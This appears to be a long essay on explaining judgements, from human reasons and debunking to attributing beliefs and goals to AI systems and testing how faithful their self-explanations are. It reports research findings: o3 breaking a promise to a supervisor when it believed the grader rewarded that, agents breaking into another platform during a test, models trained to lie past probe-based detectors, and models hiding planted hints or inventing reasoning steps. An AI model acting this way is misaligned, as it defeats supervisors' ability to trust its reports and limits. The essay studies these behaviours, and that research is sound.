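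A fourth loan officer, Paul, shows how this works for beliefs. Paul knows that 80% of people who default have missed a payment, so he gives this applicant a 0.8 probability of default. His rule is to take the share of defaulters who show a warning sign as the probability of default for anyone who shows it. The rule is bad because it ignores how many people repay despite a missed payment. But it is general, and we can use it to predict that he would have said 0.5 if half of the defaulters had missed a payment. His reasons therefore explain his estimate, even though they are not good reasons.

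These cases refute the claim that each belief must be roughly as it ought to be. They count less against Davidson's claim, which is about a person's beliefs as a whole. We can understand the wishful thinker because she thinks wishfully about only a few things. If she rejected every proposition with an unwelcome consequence, she would deny that cars can hit her and that food runs out, and we would soon doubt that she meant the same things by these words as we do. Grüne-Yanoff answers that assuming people are rational is only a sensible starting point, which we can revise as evidence comes in. We can revise any particular assumption this way, but it is hard to see how we could drop all of them at once and still say what someone believes.

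### True and false beliefs

Some beliefs cannot be explained by reasons, good or bad, as when a fever makes someone think that the walls are moving. Dray described the usual practice: "We give reasons if we can, and turn to empirical laws if we must." The philosopher Larry Laudan later argued similarly that, in the history of science, sociologists should try to explain a scientist's belief only when its rational merits do not explain it.

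The sociologist David Bloor rejected this division in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). Under his principle of symmetry, the same types of cause should explain true and false beliefs. Historians had tended to explain the acceptance of a successful theory by the evidence for it, and the acceptance of a failed theory by politics, religion or ambition. Bloor wanted them to look for both kinds of influence in both cases.

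The example of the loan officers supports him about truth. In every 100 applicants, 24 have missed a payment. If Ines predicts that all 24 will default, she will be right about 16 and wrong about 8. Her reasons are the same in all 24 cases, so it would be absurd to explain the 16 correct predictions by the evidence and the 8 wrong ones by something in her character. But the truth does help to explain her success rate. She is right about two-thirds of these applicants, although only a fifth of all applicants default, because people who miss payments really are more likely to default. Facts can also help to cause a single belief. A museum's closure helps to explain someone's belief that it is closed if they believe it because they are standing in front of its locked doors, but not if they believe it because they misremember a guidebook.

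The principle is more doubtful if we extend it from truth to rationality. The figures explain Ines's estimate, and the applicant's nervous look explains Marco's. These are different types of cause, and that difference makes Ines's estimate reasonable and Marco's a guess. Dray thought that we can usually stop once an action makes sense, but we can also ask why Ines uses Bayes' rule and Paul does not. Bloor's advice is still useful for that question. Each of them may have learned a method from the colleague who trained them, and that type of explanation works equally well for the good method and the bad one.

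### When a cause discredits a judgement

People often say "you only believe that because of how you were brought up" as a criticism. The philosopher G. A. Cohen applied it to himself. He accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. He noticed that graduate students at Oxford, where he had studied, generally accepted it, while those at Harvard generally rejected it. He had arguments for his view, but he suspected that if he had studied at Harvard, he would have found the opposite arguments convincing.

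Philosophers call an explanation that undermines a belief in this way a debunking explanation. It shows that the causes of the belief have little to do with whether the belief is true. Showing that a belief has causes is not enough to debunk it, since every belief has causes. A neuroscientist could in principle trace the events in Ines's brain from the sight of the figures to the estimate of 0.67, and this would only confirm that she had used the evidence.

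Bayes' rule shows how much an explanation can weaken a prediction as evidence. Suppose that a manager knows nothing about an applicant except that Marco predicts a default. If Marco's predictions came true as often as those based on missed payments, the manager should raise the probability of default from 0.2 to 0.67. Then the manager learns that Marco bases his predictions on whether applicants look nervous. If people who will default are no more likely to look nervous than anyone else, his prediction is no evidence of default, and the probability returns to 0.2. If they are twice as likely to look nervous, the probability is 0.33, so his prediction loses most of its weight but not all of it.

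The manager does not learn in either case that the applicant will repay. Debunking removes a reason for believing something without supplying a reason for believing the opposite. The missed payment is still in the applicant's file, and anyone who looks it up, including Marco, can assign a probability of 0.67 on good grounds. If Marco did so, his estimate would be the same as before, but its explanation would be different.

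An explanation by reasons can undermine a judgement just as much. Once the manager knows how Paul arrived at 0.8, she can no longer rely on the number as a guide to how likely the applicant is to default. But because Paul follows a definite rule, the manager can use his answer to work out the share of defaulters who have missed a payment, then combine that share with the other figures to reach an estimate of 0.67.

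## Explaining AI outputs by attributing beliefs and goals

If a friend recommends visiting a museum on Tuesday, we might explain her advice by saying she believes the museum is closed on Mondays and wants us to get in. People often explain a chatbot's advice the same way. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and other states directed at a proposition "propositional attitudes", and they disagree about whether AI systems have any.

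Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that we need attitudes such as beliefs and goals, or something close to them, to understand AI systems. Knowing which concepts are active in a model is not enough, because the concepts of killing and of humans are active whether the system represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Knowing the proposition is not enough either, because a lending program might represent that banks often refuse loans to a certain group as a belief or as a goal.

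### Behaviour or inner representation

Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* defines interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The view's best-known defenders are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows only how a stranger behaves and has to work out what the stranger believes, wants and means. The interpreter can start only by assuming that the stranger is mostly right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining. Dennett said that we take the intentional stance when we predict what a system will do from the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Someone playing chess against a computer can't follow its calculations, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming that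 it wants to win.

Here is how an interpretationist could support the claim that an assistant recommended Tuesday because it believes that the museum is closed on Mondays:

1. Collect what the assistant says and does about the museum in many situations.
2. Find beliefs and goals that make sense of most of it, such as the belief about Mondays and the goal of getting visitors in.
3. Derive new predictions, for example that the assistant will warn a user who plans to visit on a Monday.
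4. Test the predictions against those of rival explanations, such as that the assistant recommends Tuesday for everything.

If attributing a belief to the assistant explains its outputs better than any alternative, the assistant has that belief. The assistant doesn't have to be conscious, and no particular part of its network has to correspond to the belief.

On the rival view, a belief is an inner representation with the right role. Chalmers notes that most theories of what a state represents appeal to the information it carries, to how the system uses it, or to both. The steps are then different:

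1. Find a pattern of activations that varies with whether a museum is closed on a given day.
2. Check that the pattern for "closed on Mondays" was present when the assistant wrote its reply.
3. Replace it with the pattern for "open on Mondays" and see whether the recommendation changes.
4. Check that the same replacement changes other outputs that should depend on the belief, such as a week's itinerary.

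In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a neural network that played the board game Othello. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from the network's activations, to tell which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed the activations for one square from black to white, the network made moves that suited a white tile there.

The two views differ on a program that looks up every reply in an enormous table. If its behaviour is good enough, an interpretationist who considers only behaviour has to say that it has beliefs, but on the rival view it has none, because nothing inside it has the right role. For real models, behavioural and internal evidence can support each other. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) recommends looking inside, because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs work badly on language models.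 For example, we can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by asking which one they would bet on to win a dollar, but a model has no use for the dollar. The paper also argues that language models offer little behaviour to interpret because they don't plan ahead. This is less true now that models work as agents on long tasks.

### A log of an AI system's thoughts

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for explaining AI systems by their attitudes. Its central challenge, thought logging, is to build a system that reads another system's computations and lists that system's attitudes as they change. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself.

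Such a log would suggest an incomplete reason explanation of the move. If the program also had a credence of 0.9 that a rook move would win, the judgement about the queen would not explain why it moved the queen. The log would also have to show that the judgement led to the move and didn't merely precede it. Chalmers therefore proposes reason logging, which links each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial part in forming it.

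No log of a system's attitudes could be complete, since a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. One remedy is to record only the attitudes active at the time. In a neural network, these would be in the activations, while inactive beliefs, comparable to a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights.

Existing methods are far from producing such a log. Researchers edited a language model's weights so that it gave Rome as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as we would expect if it had acquired a belief. But it did not name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called". Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody specified in advance, but these mostly correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than propositions.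 In 2024 Jiahai Feng and colleagues combined probes for names and countries with a probe for which name belonged with which country, and recovered propositions such as that Greg lives in Italy. Their method finds only the kinds of proposition they chose to look for. Hardly any of these methods is designed to find goals.

Chalmers argues that we can attribute "generalised" attitudes to AI systems even if, as some people claim, these systems have no minds. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching another. Such attitudes are easy to attribute, and calling the thermostat's setting a goal adds little to an explanation of how its switch works. The attribution is more useful for a chess program, which can pursue the goal of winning through many different moves. Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often give more accurate predictions,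 but people may be unable to follow it. It can also leave out what two programs with different code have in common when both take the queen.

### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a representation inside a language model should meet to count as belief-like. Each is a matter of degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about settled questions to which we expect the model to know the answer.
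- **Coherence:** it respects logic and probability, and treats sentences with the same meaning alike. If it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in working out what to write.

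The accuracy condition serves the same purpose as Davidson's assumption that a stranger is mostly right about obvious matters. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but it is hard to know which false beliefs would be reasonable for a model trained on much of the internet. They want uniformity partly because a probe that works for every subject could reveal what a model believes about questions whose answers we don't know. They accept that a model could track the truth piecemeal, without a single representation of it.

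An explanation of an output depends most on use. A representation could be accurate, coherent and uniform without influencing what the model writes.

### What truth probes have found

A truth probe typically multiplies a model's activations by weights and adds the results, and a high total means "true". The weights define a direction in activation space. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were good at classifying simple statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested such probes on statements with "not". On a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to 40–60%, even when the training had included some other negated statements. Collin Burns and colleagues had trained a probe without labels, by making it give consistent answers to a statement and its negation, but their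 method also generalised badly.

A toy example shows how a probe can be accurate without measuring truth. Suppose that activation a is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while activation b is 1 if the city and country belong together and −1 if they don't. A probe calls a statement true if a + 2b is above 0:

| Statement | a | b | a + 2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 3 |
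| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The probe gets both statements without "not" right and both negated ones wrong. If it had been trained and tested only on statements without "not", nobody would have noticed this failure, because a and b always match on those.

In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues found two directions much like a and b in real models. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi then tested probes at every layer of four models in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). They measured each probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one has 0. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes trained on statements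 like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4. On negated statements, their AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, but the problem disappeared in the middle layers. Levinstein and Herrmann's result therefore doesn't show that models lack a representation of truth that handles negation.

Later results support this. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests whether wording alone could explain the success of earlier probes by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. The probes and a classifier given only the words were trained on statements about cities and their negations, then tested on negated statements about Spanish translations. The classifier scored 0.50, while the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a truth direction, fitted once on Qwen3-32B, with an AUROC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements. On 200 new statements in each of 15 models, the AUROC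 was between 0.94 and 1.00. But at a threshold that allowed only 1% false positives, the probe caught just half of the target cases in the median model.

Uniformity is harder to achieve. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts did much worse on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the model did have some of the information. Asking the model whether a statement is correct, instead of just presenting the statement, also changed the direction the probes found.

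Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind of truth worked well on the others, but they did little better than guessing when a model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so it had found a uniform representation. To test whether the model used this representation, the researchers added truth directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one subject mostly shifted the model slightly towards correct answers, while the general direction shifted it slightly towards incorrect ones. A representation can therefore be uniform without the model using it.

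*Represented but misread* (2026) gives a clearer example. In the base versions of two language models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, before the training that turns them into assistants, probes could perfectly separate true from false negated statements. Yet OLMo 2 made only weak use of this information in its answers, and Apertus tended to rate false statements as truer than true ones. Both models answered much better after further training. It would be wrong to explain an answer of the base Apertus model by the truth that a probe had found, because the model contained this information but did not use it correctly when answering.

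### Changing a belief to reveal a goal

Hempel pointed out that we can use behaviour to test beliefs and goals only in combination, but if we change a belief, we can infer the goal from how the behaviour changes. The o3 experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* uses this method to test whether a model aims to please its grader.

Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each version of o3 on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other read the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, so they gave the copies no behavior to imitate. Each copy was then given a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

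A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had read that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task, rather than honesty, multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68 in the late version (0.87/0.13 divided by 0.09/0.91) and by about two in the early one.

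The documents had to describe the grader and another party as wanting conflicting things, because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In an earlier attempt, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must want to follow the law, and adopted the style. From its behaviour, it seemed to want to please lawmakers, but its goal was still to please the leadership.

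The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It identified the right party in most cases, but wrongly favoured the grader in three of the four tests of a model trained to please users. Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more often, but in tests of coding style their preferences among users, leadership and European law changed little, so a general increase in obedience would not explain the shift.

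A negative result would be harder to interpret. If the two copies behaved the same way, the model might not care about the grader, or the documents might not have changed what it believed. Training on the documents could also change more than beliefs. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. An interpretationist can still accept the experiment as good evidence of a goal. Someone who thinks of beliefs as inner representations will also want to know what the documents changed inside the model.

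Investigators sometimes have to attribute a motive without such an experiment. In one case, agents broke into another company's platform during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Either motive would explain the break-in, so only the agents' other behaviour and reasoning could help to decide between the two motives.

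### Libraries and new names

Perhaps we can explain a model's outputs without attributing attitudes to it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as a cultural technology, like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald call their version of this view bibliotechnism and add that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. On this view, the assistant says that the museum is closed on Mondays because people wrote that it is and the assistant passes this on.

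One objection is that models write new sentences, which no library does. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a new sentence can inherit its meaning from existing text. A photocopied biography refers to Shakespeare because the biographer did. Similarly, a program might take the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564", replace the name with another from its data, and produce "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false but meaningful, even if nobody has written it before. Its words get their meaning from the texts they came from, and the program reliably preserves the structure that makes them a sentence.

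This reply does not cover new names for new things. Suppose a model writes a story, calls it "Marigold", and later refers to it by that name. No text in its training data uses "Marigold" for this story, so the name can't have inherited its reference from that data. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. The problem is easy to solve if the model intended to name the story. Interpretationists would count how well this intention explains the behaviour as evidence that the model had it.

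A defender of the library view could say that the name gets its reference from how readers interpret it. Lederman and Mahowald mention an account by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever on which the meaning of such text depends on what someone could learn from reading it. That could explain why "Marigold" refers to the story, but not why the model keeps using the name for the same story. The defender would also need to explain how the model keeps track of the name. That explanation could describe a mechanism without mentioning intentions, so novel reference is a challenge for the library view but doesn't refute it.

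### Role play and acceptance

A model playing Charles Darwin may assert that an invisible aether carries light waves without believing it, as an actor might. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether models come to believe what their characters believe. They used 15 historical characters and false statements that each character would have accepted. They applied truth probes, challenged the model's assertions by saying that many experts disagree, and asked questions whose answers depended on the statements.

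The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after different kinds of training. The probe column shows how far statements moved on a scale where the average false statement is at 0 and the average true statement is at 1.

| Training | Probe shift | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
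| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on bad medical advice had no historical character to play. Such training makes models behave badly in general, and Sturgeon and colleagues tested this model on other falsehoods. The reported probe shift is for falsehoods that deny or endorse historical atrocities.

The model trained on answers in character spoke fluently as the character but usually gave up its false claims when challenged, often without dropping the role. So "It said so because it was playing Darwin" explains those claims better than "It said so because it believed it". After the deeper training, the behaviour looks much more like belief, though the probe shifted much less than it did for the model trained on bad medical advice. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that probes and behaviour can each mislead on their own, and that the probes may be tracking how likely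 or coherent a statement is.

Other tests of probes in role play are less encouraging. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when separating right from wrong answers given by the same character. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to say the opposite of what they believed, as judged by their written reasoning. All the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models merely told to lie. A judge that read the models' reasoning reached 82% accuracy, but partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning.

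Philosophers also distinguish believing something from accepting it for some purpose. Throughout a trial, a defence lawyer may reason from the premise that her client is innocent while privately thinking he is guilty. Michael Bratman argued in 1992 that what we reasonably accept can vary with context, but what we reasonably believe at a given time does not. Perhaps a language model only accepts claims and never believes them. If a tour company instructs an assistant that the museum is closed on Mondays, the assistant may rely on this in one conversation and write the opposite in the next.

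To tell acceptance from belief, we have to test the same claim in different contexts. We could remove the instructions, change the assistant's role, or ask it to plan a trip for someone who would lose money if the museum were closed. If the assistant stops relying on the claim when only the purpose of the conversation changes, it had probably only accepted it. If it stops when we remove the instructions, the result is less clear, because we have also removed its evidence for the claim. Either way, "It was taking for granted that the museum is closed on Mondays" may be a good explanation of its recommendation in the original conversation. To predict what it will do elsewhere, we need the stronger claim that it believes the museum is closed on Mondays.

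### More than one attribution

An assistant that says a closed museum is open may be mistaken or may want to mislead, and its other answers may show which. But Davidson thought that more than one scheme of interpretation could fit all the evidence. He saw the choice between them as harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Probes face a worse version of this problem. To train one, researchers need statements already known to be true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that among such statements, truth nearly always coincides with being easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe that tracks one of these other properties may do as well as one that tracks truth until someone applies it to an open question, where nobody knows the right answer to check it against. Testing probes on popular misconceptions would at least help distinguish those that track truth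 from those that track common opinion.

A model may sometimes have no definite belief. If its answer changes with the wording of the question, Chalmers suggests treating it like a person who is between believing and not believing. A probe that can only output "true" or "false" would miss this. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes a probe with more than two classes.

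What a belief is about may also depend on things outside the system. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid that looks and behaves like water is a different substance. People there who say "water" have beliefs about that substance, even if everything in their heads matches what is in ours. On this view, a model's activations alone can't determine what its beliefs are about. Chalmers replies that we can include the environment in the interpretation or use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". Either is usually enough to explain an output.

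### "It only predicts the next word"

Some critics argue that a language model can't know or believe anything because it only predicts the next word. This resembles a debunking argument, since it dismisses the model's outputs as evidence of belief because of how they were produced. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the critics confuse what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet humans evolved to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them survive and reproduce. Representing the truth might likewise help a model predict text. Chalmers adds that later training often rewards true answers directly.

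A better version of the argument is that language models learn from text written by people who have beliefs, so a model that merely imitated this text would also write "I believe that the museum is closed on Mondays". If a model that has the belief and one that only imitates are equally likely to write the sentence, by Bayes' rule the sentence is no evidence that the model has the belief.

But this takes away one reason for attributing the belief without giving us a reason to deny it, as when the bank manager learned how Marco makes his predictions. The argument also has little force against other kinds of evidence. When researchers altered a tile in the Othello network's activations, its moves changed to suit, which is hard to dismiss as copying what believers write. An interpretationist can add that an imitator that did everything a believer would do, in every kind of situation, would be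 a believer. We therefore need to find out how far the imitation extends, for example whether the assistant that says the museum is closed on Mondays will also refuse to book a Monday ticket.

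## Explanations that AI systems give of themselves

Suppose an assistant recommends visiting a museum on Tuesday and, when asked why, replies, "Because the museum is closed on Mondays." It produces this reply in the same way as the recommendation, from a text that now includes the recommendation and the question. This process does not guarantee that the reply draws on whatever led to the recommendation.

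Suppose an AI assistant recommends a visit on Tuesday and, when asked why, replies that the place is closed on Monday. The reply may be a report of how the assistant reached its recommendation, in which case it is true only if the closure, or the assistant's information about it, made a difference to the recommendation. It may be an argument for going on Tuesday, which can be a good one whatever led the assistant to recommend that day. Or it may be a guess about what assistants usually base such advice on, which an outsider could make just as well. The reply can be any or all of these, and its wording doesn't show which.

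We can check the argument by looking up the opening hours, but to check the report we have to find out what would have changed the recommendation. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar distinction about language models' accounts of human decisions. A plausible account shows only that the model can write plausible accounts. To count as an explanation, the account needs evidence that someone who made up a reason after learning the decision could not match.

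*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a model's written reasoning to explain its answer faithfully. The steps must matter to the answer, the answer must really depend on them, they must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition seems wrong, because unsound reasoning can also explain a judgement, as it did for the loan officer Paul. Barez and colleagues concede that a model can reason incorrectly and describe this faithfully.

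### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it answers without writing any steps. They found two parallel paths. In the first, which handles approximate size, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums of about 92. In the second, which handles only last digits, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5, much like an entry in a memorised table. Together, the paths produce 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

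When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. This explanation proves that the sum is 95 and is right as a guess about how people add, but it is false as a report of what the model did, because the circuit that the researchers found doesn't carry a 1. The model had presumably learned to describe addition from texts by people who carry the 1, while its training shaped the circuit without providing a description of it.

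*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes another method that schools don't teach. Three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a spring-shaped curve, and add them by rotating. If a full turn stands for ten, 6 is six-tenths of a turn and 9 is nine-tenths. Adding them gives one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5, the last digit of 15.

The model's wrong answers would not easily reveal that its report was false. A pupil who forgets to carry gets 85, and a network that underestimates the size might get 85 too. The researchers could tell the methods apart because they looked inside the model.

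### Planting a hint

Researchers can test stated reasons without looking inside if they supply one of the causes themselves. *CRoS* (2026) sets out the procedure clearly:

1. Collect questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the suggested answer.
4. Count how often its reasoning acknowledges that the hint influenced the answer.

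Suppose the model gets 500 questions right, changes its answer on 100 of them, and acknowledges the hint in 25 of those. Its score is 25%. The other 400 questions don't count because the hint didn't change the model's answer, so failing to mention it isn't an omission. *CRoS* also uses questions without listed options, so that the model is unlikely to give the suggested answer by chance.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, and the models then often chose the option in that position on new questions. The models' explanations never mentioned the ordering and instead gave detailed reasons for whichever option the model had picked. According to Barez and colleagues, biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of tasks.

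In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two models trained to reason at length mentioned hints that had changed their answers. They used six kinds of hint, such as a suggestion from the user or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned these hints in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

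Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and the kind of training predicted the rate better than model size did. Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints in which a user suggested an answer, but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

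These percentages depend partly on how acknowledgements are classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap, and Young infers from it that the models suppress what they have recognised. But a final answer is usually short and leaves out most of the reasoning, and a keyword shows only that the model mentioned the hint, not that it admitted being influenced by it. Still, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

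Most of these tests examine reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, instead asked four small models to explain their answers afterwards. Each question came with a sentence saying that an expert had settled on a particular wrong option. The three models in the main analysis chose that option about 22% of the time without the sentence, and 64 to 68 percentage points more often with it. The models then had to complete "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Three of the four attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

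Eftekharizadeh points out that these omissions could occur because the computation that writes the explanation never uses the hint, or because it uses the hint without naming it. To find out which, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that encoded which option the expert had named, and altered it while the model was explaining its answer. This had a clear effect in the most promising case, but a direction fitted to scrambled labels, which carried no information about the hint, produced 61–76% of that effect. The experiments therefore do not establish whether the explanations drew on the real cause.

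Lindsey and colleagues had more success with one case, in which they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required a cosine too hard for it to calculate, along with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that went from a cosine of 0.8 to an answer of 4, but internally it had started from the 4 and worked out that the cosine would have to be 0.8.

### When the written steps do the work

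Reasoning that a model writes before its answer has an advantage over an explanation it gives afterwards, because each written step becomes input to the next. If the model writes "carry the 1" before it adds the tens, the 1 is part of the input to that addition, and the model may be using exactly the method taught in school.

But the steps don't always have this role. Barez and colleagues describe a model finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It wrongly calculates the hypotenuse as 16, then writes that it is adding "the hypotenuse length of 13" and gets the right answer, 30. Using 16 would have given 33. The 13 must have come from somewhere else, perhaps from memory, since 5, 12 and 13 are the sides of a well-known right-angled triangle.

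To test whether a reasoning step explains a model's answer, we can change the step and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same whatever the step says, the step doesn't explain it. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. One likely reason, according to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), is that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. On easier questions, a model may settle on an answer early and go on writing steps that no longer affect it.

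Researchers often don't check whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and it classified 217 as relying on a model's written steps as an account of how that model worked.

### People who misreport their reasons

People make the same kind of mistake. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have influenced them, nearly all of the shoppers said no.

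Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements. When asked for a reason, people rely on common ideas about what influences people, and they are right when those ideas happen to fit the case. Nisbett and Wilson cited experiments in which participants' reports of what had influenced them closely matched the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. Wang mentions later work in which experimenters secretly switched the outcome of people's choices, and people gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made.

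Some of what the shoppers said about the stockings may have been true. Suppose a shopper examined the pairs from left to right, and the last pair felt softest because it was last. If that impression led to the choice, "It felt softer" would be a true report that leaves out an earlier cause.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, similarly object to hint tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might make a model look at an option more closely and find an argument for it, and that argument might then produce the answer. This is a fair defence of some omissions, but not of the cosine example, where the model stated a calculation it never performed. Even a true report can mislead if it leaves out the hint, because a reader who knew about the hint would trust the answer less.

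### Whether a model knows more than an outsider

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders can be adapted to test language models. If a model's account of itself is no better than one that another model could give from the same evidence, it is probably a guess about systems of that kind. Philosophers say that someone has privileged access to their own mental states if they can know them in a way that others can't. For example, you can feel your own hunger, while others have to infer it from your behaviour.

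Some apparent self-knowledge does not require introspection. A model can estimate from a passage it has written whether its temperature (the randomness of its word choice) was high or low, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) notes that a different model does this equally well from the same text.

In other cases the evidence conflicts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, who trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's. The first model's predictions were better, although both had learned from the same behaviour. But when Siyuan Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched the probabilities from similar models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore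 proposes examining a model's internals to check whether its report uses the same computation as its decision.

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, make decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a similar case, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

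(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score is 0.1/0.3, or about 33%. The models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had made the same decision, even when the other models were stronger.

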